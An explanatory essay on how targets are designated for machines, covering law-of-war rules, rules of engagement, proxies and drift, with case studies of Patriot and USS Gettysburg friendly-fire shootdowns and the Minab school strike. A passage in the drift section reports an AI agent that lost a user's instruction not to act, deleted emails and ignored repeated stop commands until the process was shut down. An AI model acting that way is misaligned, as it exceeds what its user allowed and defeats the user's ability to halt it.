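# Specifying whom an AI system is permitted to act against

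## What it means to tell a machine whom it may act against

A designation is a decision that somebody may act against a given person, object or computer system, together with the written or coded form of that decision. Armies, police forces and makers of security software all issue designations, and a growing share go to machines. A soldier told to "engage hostile forces" can interpret the order using what officers have explained about who the enemy is. The soldier can also look for uniforms and weapons, shout a warning, watch what happens next and ask somebody if still unsure. A program can't act on the word "hostile" until a person has replaced it with something a sensor or database can supply, such as a radar echo of a certain shape, a telephone number or a speed above some limit.

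That measurable stand-in, or proxy, never exactly matches what the rule is about. No sensor detects enmity, for example. A designation can therefore be lawful as written and still pick out the wrong people when a machine applies it.

How much this matters depends partly on what the machine does when it finds a match. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon system, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. It compares sensor readings, such as heat, shape, weight or movement, with a stored "target profile", a pattern that represents the intended kind of target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, treats landmines as a rudimentary example. They fit the definition in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) because a mine attacks whatever presses on it hard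 enough.

A decision-support system only proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can kill immediately, whereas one by a decision-support system does harm only if people act on it. They add that the distinction can be unclear in practice. Support systems are also used earlier, while staff are drawing up target lists, so they can shape an attack long before it happens.

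### Six ways to write a designation

The simplest way to specify a target is by name. A target list records named people, places or objects that a commander has approved for action, and a no-strike list records places and objects that nobody may attack. A machine cannot detect a name, so it matches a face to a photograph, a telephone to a subscriber record or a building to a pair of coordinates. It can identify a telephone correctly when someone other than the target is carrying it.

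Commanders who do not know their targets' names can designate anyone who belongs to a particular army or armed group. A uniform is a fair proxy for membership where fighters wear one. Where they do not, analysts rely on contacts, movements, telephone use, age and sex. So-called signature strikes worked this way, using drones to attack groups of men whose identities the attacker did not know but who showed characteristics the attacker associated with terrorism. *Targeting People* (2019), written by Maya Brehm for the British campaign group Article 36, collects the objections that the categories behind such strikes do not match the legal ones well and that they weaken the protection of civilian men of "military age" in particular. Brehm argues that even a detected firearm, combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location, would not be enough to make the person handling it a valid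 target.

A designation by conduct covers anyone who does a certain thing, such as opening fire, driving at a checkpoint without slowing, or encrypting a company's files in bulk. The machine measures speed, heading, radio emissions or a sequence of operations, and these measurements tend to miss the person's purpose. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base in wartime. A camera would record the same theft whatever the motive. Yet a thief acting for personal gain is still legally protected from attack, while one who means to help the enemy loses that protection for as long as the participation in hostilities lasts.

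When targets are designated by sensor pattern, that proxy more or less becomes the rule, because the weapon attacks whatever matches it. Some patterns are much safer than others. The ICRC argues that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a profile built on the sonar signature, shape and course of an enemy submarine, while a profile for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could easily match similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

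Targets can also be specified by place and time, as anything that enters a given zone between certain hours. Position and time are easy to measure but are weak evidence of hostility. A force can make them stronger evidence by first clearing everyone else out of the zone, as it does when it fences a minefield. Brehm worries that such zones quietly shift the burden of proof, so that people inside may have to show that they are not targets, when the attacker ought to show that they are.

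The newest form is stated scope, the set of systems or people that an operator has authorised an AI agent to act on. An agent here is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks by itself. The operator writes the scope in ordinary words or as a list of addresses. To judge whether a target is in scope, the agent uses proxies. These are the operator's text, for as long as the agent still has access to it, and technical signs such as a domain name, which do not reliably show who owns a machine.

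How much of the choice of target is left to the system depends largely on how complete the instruction is at launch. In *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) use the term "goal-specification granularity" for how much of the operative decision-making the human has fixed when configuring and starting the system. A person who approves each step of an intrusion retains control of the decisions, while a person who sets a broad goal and then stops supervising lets the system partly decide whom to act against. Saito and colleagues sort operations into five levels of granularity, and find that existing technical instruments for AI governance neither log nor report it.

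### What the law of war requires

Many of the relevant rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States is not a party to it, but the ICRC counts the core rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. The central rule, distinction, requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.

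To be a military objective, an object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Because circumstances change, a written classification can go out of date. A tank or a warship qualifies by its nature and will generally continue to qualify. A hotel qualifies by its use while troops are sleeping in it. A civilian vehicle requisitioned by an army qualifies while it carries soldiers to the front, and stops being a target when that use ends. An entry that lists such a vehicle as a military objective is therefore incomplete unless it includes the time when that classification applies.

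People are harder to classify. Members of a state's armed forces are combatants, apart from medical staff and chaplains. Members of an armed group may have no uniform or formal enlistment, so the ICRC looks at whether a person has a continuous combat function in the group. A US Marine Corps lawyer explains in *Totality of the Circumstances* (2017) that opponents may attack such a person at any time unless he effectively withdraws from the group. Everybody else is a civilian, and civilians lose their protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities".

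The ICRC's guidance on that phrase is Melzer (2009), *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*. It sets three conditions, and an act must meet all of them:

- The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to inflict death, injury or destruction on protected people or objects.
- It must cause that harm directly, either in one causal step or as an integral part of a concrete and coordinated operation that does so.
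- Its specific design must be to cause that harm in support of one party to the conflict and to the detriment of another.

In the examples that Saito and colleagues draw from the guidance, a lookout at an ambush takes a direct part in hostilities, as does someone who plants a roadside bomb. Someone who finances weapons or assembles the bomb's parts does not. Very little of this is visible from the air, and the lookout may no longer count as taking a direct part after going home.

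Nobody may attack a person who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. A person is out of the fight if they are in the enemy's power, clearly express an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. The rule also protects people whom the attacker does not recognise as out of the fight but should, in the circumstances.

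The ICRC doubts that a machine can respect this rule. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to shoulder it may look much alike to a sensor. States also disagree about the white flag, which France and Belgium read as surrender and Canada and the United States read as a wish to negotiate. In reply, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that the law requires a clear expression of surrender and does not require the attacker to know what the person is thinking. It adds that machines can already recognise dropped weapons and raised hands, and that in a war between uniformed armies, distinction is often just a matter of recognising objects such as tanks.

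The two positions differ less on tanks than they seem to, since the ICRC would also allow autonomous weapons against objects that are military by nature. The unconscious soldier is a harder case because he gives no signal. The essay relies on a rule from the trials after the Second World War that attackers are judged only on their assessment of the information reasonably available to them. Under that rule, a pilot need not know what an infantryman in the trench would have seen.

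The duty to verify limits that argument. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is a military objective, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. In the ICRC's view, an attacker who chooses an autonomous weapon must still take the precautions for civilians that another weapon would have made feasible, such as letting a human intervene before the strike. The essay takes a similar position, since it makes the lawfulness of a strike depend partly on whether another weapon would have spared civilians. The remaining disagreement is over whether a machine's poor judgement of people justifies banning a class of weapon or only forbidding particular uses of it.

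The Protocol requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one, and to presume, when in doubt, that a house, school or place of worship is not being used to support military action. The 2016 version of the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* denied that the law contained any such presumption. One reason it gave, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, was that a presumption could encourage defenders to stop keeping military objectives apart from civilians. The department reversed its position in 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

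A second Lieber Institute commentary on the revision complains that nobody has ever said how much information is required, and that the manual's answer is to require good faith. When it announced the change, the Department of Defense affirmed that commanders may still act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments. No authority holds that the slightest doubt bars an attack, according to Lawfare, but some levels of doubt must be too high for good faith. A commander can work with a standard this loose, but a program that scores its targets needs a numerical cut-off, such as 0.6 or 0.9. The law supplies none, so whoever sets the cut-off decides how much doubt it takes to protect a civilian.

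### What rules of engagement add

A military's rules of engagement are its orders on when, where and against whom its members may use force. They reflect policy as well as law, and may be stricter than the law. The US standing rules date from 2005 and were still in effect when military lawyers described them in the *Operational Law Handbook 2020*. Parts of them are secret, but the main definitions are public.

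Two of those definitions concern conduct. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people or property it has designated for protection. This includes force that impedes the mission of US forces. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force of the same kind. Under the rules, "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. US troops may respond to either in self-defence, whatever other limits apply to their mission.

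Once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, troops may attack its members without waiting for them to do anything, unless they are surrendering or out of the fight. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* states that "the basis for engagement shifts from conduct to status". This makes the decision simpler and identification more important, because a soldier must still determine whether the person ahead belongs to the force. Positive identification is the degree of certainty that the rules require before anyone attacks a target. US infantrymen in Afghanistan could fire on seeing a hostile act or hostile intent, but had to identify other targets positively.

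Hostile intent is the loosest of these ideas. Gaston (2017), in a study for the Global Public Policy Institute, quotes an investigator who said that the way US troops used self-defence and hostile intent was one of the main causes of civilian casualties in Afghanistan in 2011 and 2012. Most European states read self-defence more narrowly, but Gaston reports that this makes soldiers less able to respond to ambiguous threats to themselves or to the civilians around them.

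Troops partly solve this problem by getting people to show their intent. At a well-designed checkpoint, drivers encounter signs, loudspeakers, barriers and warning shots in turn, and soldiers learn something from the reaction to each. These reactions are still a proxy for intent, and a frightened or confused driver can react in a way that looks hostile. But the soldiers gather new evidence at each step, unlike a weapon that simply waits for a match.

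### Police and cyber work

War is unusual in allowing force against people because of the group they belong to. Police officers ordinarily need grounds against the particular individual, such as a reasonable suspicion that the person has committed an offence, or a court's warrant. Even the US military changes its rules when it does police work. Under its standing rules of engagement, commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless it is restricted or reserved for higher approval. Under its separate rules for law enforcement and civil support, they need the Secretary of Defense's permission to use any weapon or tactic that the rules do not already approve. A police watchlist is therefore narrower than a military target list and falls under different law, even where the two use similar software.

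In civilian cyber work, whether a system is a permitted target depends mostly on its owner's consent, not on guilt or hostility. A company hires testers to break into its own network, and the written scope lists the systems they may attack. The same intrusion into a neighbouring company's network is ordinarily a crime, even if the two networks look alike from outside. Permission is a fact about people and contracts, and a program can only infer it from an address or a line in its instructions.

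### Drift, spoofing and automation bias

A designation can drift even when nobody attacks it, meaning that a gap grows between those it picks out and those its authors meant it to cover. Drift can start with a change in the world, in the category, or in the system that applies the designation.

An entry can become outdated, as when the troops leave the hotel but its coordinates stay on the list. Armies have long had the same problem with printed rules. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* advises commands to print new rules on card of a different colour and destroy the old cards, or to put an "as of" date on every card.

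A designation can come to cover more people without anyone adding a name. This happens, for example, when officers begin to interpret "hostile intent" more broadly, or when an analyst lowers the score above which a program flags a person as a fighter.

Sometimes the system itself loses or reinterprets its limits. Saito and colleagues describe a case from February 2026 in which a user told an agent built with the OpenClaw software to look through an inbox and suggest deletions, without acting on its own. The instruction was clear, but the agent dropped the restriction from its record of the conversation when it compressed that record to save space. It then began deleting emails and continued despite repeated commands to stop, until the user physically shut the process down.

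Spoofing, by contrast, needs an adversary, who gives false signals about who is who. A deceiver can make a protected party look hostile, so that a system attacks it, or make a hostile party look protected, so that the system lets it through. The law permits some deception in war but forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by abusing their trust in legal protection, which is called perfidy. Defending against one kind of spoofing can weaken the defence against the other. If a system holds fire at any sign of protected status, an enemy gains by faking one, while if it fires quickly on any hostile signal, a forged one becomes more dangerous. The ICRC holds that anyone who activates an autonomous weapon must understand beforehand how it will react to deception.

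Human review ought to catch some of this. Its main weakness is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Blanchard and Bruun warn that this bias can turn the person in charge into a passive approver of recommendations. Passive approvals look the same in the records as careful ones.

### Five questions

Five questions are worth asking about any designation, whether on paper or in code: who writes it, what form it takes, what proxy a person or machine uses to apply it, what happens when there is doubt, and when it expires.

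Suppose a soldier's card declares a militia to be a hostile force. A senior authority wrote the declaration, since few people hold the power to make one. It designates people by membership. The proxy for membership is whatever marks out the militia's members, and if they wear no uniform, recognizing them depends largely on the soldier's training and eyesight. In doubt, the soldier is guided by positive identification and the presumption of civilian status. The card may carry an "as of" date, which shows when the rule was current but not when it ends. If somebody loads the same declaration into a program, even its authorship changes, because the engineer who chooses the proxy and sets the cut-off has written part of the designation, probably without any authority to declare anyone hostile.

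## Air defences that fired on their own side

In air defence, engineers specify an unusually large share of what counts as a target. A crew may have only a minute before a missile arrives, which is too little time to work out from scratch what each radar echo is. The system sorts the echoes by rules stored beforehand, and the crew mostly sees the result. Friendly-fire incidents are useful for studying those rules because investigators can examine evidence from the aircraft as well as from the unit that fired.

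### From a radar echo to a target

A radar picks up a series of echoes, and a computer joins them into a track, a moving point with a position, height, speed and heading. To identify whose aircraft it is, the system normally starts with identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery or ship sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back a coded reply. Armed forces encrypt the exchange so that an enemy cannot easily fake a reply. They used a standard called Mode 4 in 2003 and have more recently used its successor, Mode 5.

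Despite its name, identification friend or foe (IFF) can only identify friends. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much harder to interpret. An enemy aircraft will not reply, but neither will a friendly one whose transponder has lost power or holds the wrong code, and sometimes the fault is in the interrogating equipment. An airliner cannot reply to an encrypted query either, because it carries no military codes.

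The computer also compares the track's speed, height and path with stored criteria for each kind of threat. A ballistic missile comes down steeply and very fast, while an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, flies towards the radar. Each set of criteria is a kind of target profile, and an aircraft descending to land near a battery may fit one.

Two other sources of information can correct a mistake at this stage. Commanders can set aside corridors for returning aircraft, so a crew that knows the plan can infer that a track at the right height on the right route is probably a friend. Other units can also share what they know over Link 16, a military radio data network that carries aircraft's reports of their own positions, along with tracks from ships and radar planes. The computer then has to match each reported position to the radar echo from the same aircraft.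 If it fails, one crew's display may show the aircraft as unknown while another's shows it as friendly.

Finally, an operator looks at a symbol for friend, unknown or hostile and decides whether to fire, hold fire or ask somebody. In some modes the system does nearly everything and the operator's main power is to stop it.

### How little silence proves

When a radar contact doesn't reply to an identification signal, the chance that it is an enemy depends heavily on how many friends are in the air. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, studied the Patriot air-defence missile system after the invasion of Iraq. Over 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, a ratio the board put at 4,000 friends to each enemy.

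Suppose one friendly transponder in 100 fails to answer and an enemy never answers. Out of 4,000 friendly aircraft and one enemy missile, 40 aircraft and the missile will be silent. If a tenth of those silent aircraft also pass the flight-path test for a missile, four aircraft and the missile are left, and a crew that fires at every match will be wrong four times out of five. With stricter criteria that only one silent aircraft in 100 meets, the average falls to 0.4 aircraft per missile, and most matches are real missiles.

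The failure rates in this example are invented, and no single battery saw all 41,000 flights. But the board made a similar point about the real war. It estimated that the about 60 Patriot units deployed had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very improbable failure could end in a shootdown.

### The Tornado and the Patriot battery

The Patriot batteries in Iraq were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. Commanders had not designated aircraft as targets, but the batteries shot down two that the system had classified as missiles and therefore treated as permitted targets.

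The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado GR4A, one of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its board of inquiry, quoted in The Register's *Patriot missile*, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They queried the track by IFF, got no answer and fired in self-defence. Their missile killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

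According to the British board, Patriot classified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, "including the lack of an IFF response". The crew's IFF check may therefore have added very little, because the missing response had already helped produce the symbol they were checking. The flight criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent to the base. The board thought the criteria "should have been much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.

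Flight International (2004) reports that the battery was also operating autonomously, with nobody to consult, because its communications suite was still in transit from the United States. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it focused on generic threats rather than on Iraqi weapons or false alarms. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

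The Tornado's failure to answer IFF queries is harder to explain. Ground crew had tested its Mode 4 equipment successfully before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. It concluded that the IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not show, and that a reply would have prevented the engagement.

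Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of Patriot, told The Register that the battery's data recorder had not been running, so nobody could confirm that the crew had queried the Tornado properly. He also questioned the Tornado's classification as an anti-radiation missile. The only such missile in the region, he said, was the American HARM, which flies at about twice the speed of sound, while the Tornado was subsonic. If he was right, the classification criteria could not distinguish the Tornado from a much faster missile, and any real anti-radiation missile the battery detected would have been American.

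The investigation by US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, put more weight on the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports its conclusions that the IFF failure led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, and that the Patriot crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement without negligence. The IFF failure explains why the system did not mark the Tornado as a friend, but not why it marked it as a missile, which was a result of the classification criteria. The British board counted both the failure and the criteria as contributory factors, along with the rules of engagement and the Patriot crew's doctrine and training.

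Two days after the Tornado's loss, a US F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had targeted him. He assumed the radar was an enemy's and fired on it, but it belonged to a Patriot battery. On 2 April two Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18C returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Patriot system had apparently classified the jet as a ballistic missile. Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot unit, described operators seeing ballistic missiles on their screens that were actually friendly aircraft or nothing at all.

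The Defense Science Board reviewed all of these incidents together and judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles. But it said that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix. It also found that air-defence systems shared much less data than planners assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Its third criticism was that Patriot operated largely automatically, which would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended repairing Mode 4, creating safe return corridors and giving operators more control.

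### USS Gettysburg

Twenty-one years later, the crew of the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg made a similar mistake, though they had much more help around them. The ship was in charge of air defence for the USS Harry S. Truman carrier group in the Red Sea. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the group first struck the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of northern Yemen, and the Houthis retaliated sooner than the crew expected. A US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said that the carrier group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones.

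The Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page investigation in December 2025, and much of it describes faulty equipment. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the report's list of recurring IFF failures, which included stale data and replies that the ship's systems did not match to the right tracks. Link 16 had been unreliable for weeks. A radar plane overhead had trouble with its radar, and the Gettysburg had reduced its own radar coverage while a helicopter landed. The sailors on duty did not know that IFF was out of order.

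When IFF works, a missing reply is at least some evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because most friends answer. But if the ship's own equipment is broken, friends and enemies seem equally silent, so a missing reply is not evidence of either. The crew could not allow for this because nobody had told them the equipment was broken.

The Gettysburg's crew had little else to go on. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of supply ships had cut group training at sea from a planned ten days to two, and that the Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The ship took no part in planning the strikes, and members of the watch team did not understand when or how the aircraft would return, which would limit the usefulness of any agreed return route.

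Air Force Times reconstructs the last minutes from the report. Commanders had reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain, and some messages about their return went unacknowledged. A new watch had just taken over. Two F/A-18F Super Hornets were still approaching the carrier, but people on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The ship's system showed the two jets as "unknown", and the crew mistook them for cruise missiles.

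Between 11.25 and 11.26 p.m. UTC, the Gettysburg fired a missile at each jet. The first crew watched the missile change course towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second crew accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. On board the carrier, the group's legal officer had noticed friendly symbols on a supposed cruise missile, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us". Even so, almost five minutes passed before the battle watch captain ordered anybody to hold or cease fire. The Gettysburg had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

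Investigators put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent" given the information available to him. They wrote that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him recover. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports that they also found that sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but failed to give "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a senior is about to make a mistake. The investigators concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, although the launch times suggest that he had only about a minute to do so. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess the risk that had built up in the group.

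Air Force Times says the Navy relieved the captain in January 2025, while The Washington Times (2025) describes his departure as the end of a standard two-year tour. The Navy has not published the penalties it imposed.

### The F-15Es over Kuwait

In the largest and least explained of these losses, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15E fighters on 2 March 2026, early in the US campaign against Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that the shootdown happened during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, and that the cause was under investigation.

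A fighter, rather than a missile battery, may have shot down the three USAF F-15Es. According to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, the Wall Street Journal attributed the losses to a Kuwaiti F/A-18, citing three people familiar with initial reports. Both types of aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, so The Aviationist asks in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) why the pilot did not identify the F-15Es before firing. A video, still unauthenticated when The Aviationist discussed it, seems to show a close-range engagement, in which the pilot could probably have recognised an F-15E by eye.

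No public findings settle this. In late September 2026, Valduga wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) that the misidentification was still only partly explained. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as losses to friendly fire and gives no cause. In a later case, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. CENTCOM's preliminary investigation attributed this to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz confirmed* (2026).

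### Bad rules or bad judgement?

The Tornado shootdown is the best evidence for blaming criteria and technology. The crew that fired obeyed their rules of engagement, and the track met every criterion, so CENTCOM's finding that they did nothing wrong is evidence that the rules were at fault. Their training was also at fault, but mainly because it had taught them to rely on those criteria, so better-disciplined soldiers would probably have fired just as quickly.

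People were more at fault on the Gettysburg. The system showed the jets as unknown, which was reasonable given the information it had, and the crew concluded that they were missiles. The Washington Times quotes the report as saying that the crew should have known otherwise from "multiple data points". Expectation also misled the crew of another cruiser, USS Vincennes, who mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter in 1988. An analyst told the American Homefront Project (2025) that those watching the display thought they saw an F-14 descending to attack their ship.

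Still, the Navy's public summary puts too much weight on human factors, since one captain cannot fully explain a fault that other ships shared. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists poor integrated training, backup and cohesion as contributing factors but leaves out the equipment. A Navy officer told reporters, including TWZ's, that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems affected ships across the fleet. Another said that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the ships' combat system.

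Both explanations also pass the test of whether fixing the problem would have saved the aircraft. A transponder reply would have saved the Tornado, and a short wait probably would have too. Working IFF would have identified the Super Hornets, and a sailor who spoke up might have stopped the launch. The evidence from Kuwait cannot settle which explanation is better. If the close-range video is genuine, it would point towards the pilot's judgement, but it would not reveal what his instruments showed or what his controllers had told him.

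Transponders will go on failing and tired people will go on making mistakes, so crews need to know what to do about a silent track. Holding fire until there is positive evidence of an enemy would have prevented both shootdowns. But a battery that waits too long to fire at a real anti-radiation missile may lose its radar and its crew, and the Houthis really were firing cruise missiles that night. Criteria based on the weapons the enemy actually has would reduce false matches without making crews wait.

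The Defense Science Board's remedy, more control for the operator, is harder to assess after the Gettysburg. There a person did make the decision, but he didn't know that the ship's IFF was broken and could no longer identify friendly aircraft. More control would have helped him only if somebody had also told him about the fault.

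## The target list behind the Minab school strike

An air-defence crew may have a minute to classify something flying towards it, but planners can study a building for months and choose when to attack it. The extra time ought to prevent mistakes, but the building's entry on the target list can also become outdated in those months.

An outdated target list seems to have led to the strike on a school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a naval base, and US records still listed it as a military target.

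### How a building gets onto the list

The US military calls a site it selects in advance a deliberate target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes CENTCOM's list of such targets, which the military has compiled over decades. A site usually enters the targeting process when an analyst or planner nominates it as something that serves the enemy's forces.

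The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, keeps the basic record of what the site is. Its main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The record includes a code for the type of facility, which planners can use without looking at the evidence behind it.

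Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that US doctrine requires targeting officers to confirm a site's current status from all the available intelligence before they treat it as a lawful target. If the Defense Intelligence Agency's material is old, officers should update it with satellite images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Commanders can also ask for target vetting, a separate check on whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. Vetting is optional, but a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip it for the first day of a new campaign.

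Military lawyers review the nominated targets at each level of command, and planners check them against the no-strike list of schools, hospitals, mosques and other protected sites. A commander then decides whether to approve the strike. In the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike, reviewers look at the target again, and if something seems odd, they can have software compare old and new satellite images of it.

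Much of this checking can depend on a single fact. A lawyer who reads that a building is a naval facility will correctly conclude that it is a lawful target. If the vetting officer, the lawyer and the commander all take the building's classification from the same database entry, they have made only one check between them. Only someone who looks at a recent picture, or at a no-strike list that other people have kept up to date, can discover that the entry is wrong.

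### How the Minab entry went out of date

The school shares a block with buildings of the Revolutionary Guard's navy, which US commanders had made a top target. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times (2026) show that the school building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. They also show that nearby watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was marked on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Reuters visual investigation *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that the school had a website and had been visible online for years.

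One American analyst did notice the changes and recorded them in 2019, according to The Decoder, but used a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. A US official gave a similar account to the Associated Press, reported in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, and added that the people who developed the target did not know the building was a school. Officials reviewed the site several times after the analyst's note, but nobody changed the database entry. The Pentagon has been trying to replace MIDB with a more automated system called MARS, but the project is years late.

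Press accounts usually attribute the strike to old imagery, and The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, some three years after the fence and entrances had appeared. A careful analyst could then have recognised the school in it, so newer images would not have been enough unless someone also compared them with the site's classification.

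Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed alerts that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Harici reports that both MIDB and MARS indicated that the information needed updating.

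These warnings were about the age of the data, and none of the accounts describes one that identified this building as a school. If a large part of the list carried the same alert, Minab would not have stood out, but commanders would still have been warned that they did not know what some of their targets had become. An alert that a commander can dismiss is also a much weaker safeguard than an expiry date, because the entry stays usable until somebody corrects it.

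The no-strike list should have served as a second check on the target list, but people at the Pentagon knew it was out of date, Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press. His office had been updating the no-strike list, but the work stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff. Another former official called the bombing a natural result of such cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

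The cuts ended one effort that might have caught the error, but they did not cause it. The school was about a decade old by the time of the cuts, and the list was already out of date when Bryant joined the office in 2024. Officials have not disclosed enough to tell whether the staff would have reached Minab by February 2026.

### The strike and the inquiry

When teachers heard that bombs were falling on Tehran, they began calling parents to collect their children. Many families were still on their way when the first missile struck. Accounts collected by Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths in war, place that strike between about 11.15 and 11.30 a.m. Airwars counts at least two missiles, while other reports mention three. The Associated Press found damage to at least five buildings in the compound.

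The best-supported estimates of the death toll run from 156 to 168. Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, announced a final figure of 156 in April, replacing an earlier official count of 168. His total comprises 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. In a separate count based on public sources, Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian officials and state media initially gave figures of 175 or more.

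The physical evidence indicates that US forces hit the school, although President Trump at first blamed Iran and later said he did not think US forces were responsible. Fragments from the site were consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States uses in this war, and a verified video shows a Tomahawk hitting the base next to the school. The military's preliminary inquiry also concluded in March that US forces were responsible, The New York Times reported. It found that CENTCOM officers had drawn up the coordinates from outdated DIA data that coded the school building as a military target.

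The missiles therefore seem to have hit the building that planners had selected. Better guidance would only have hit the school more precisely.

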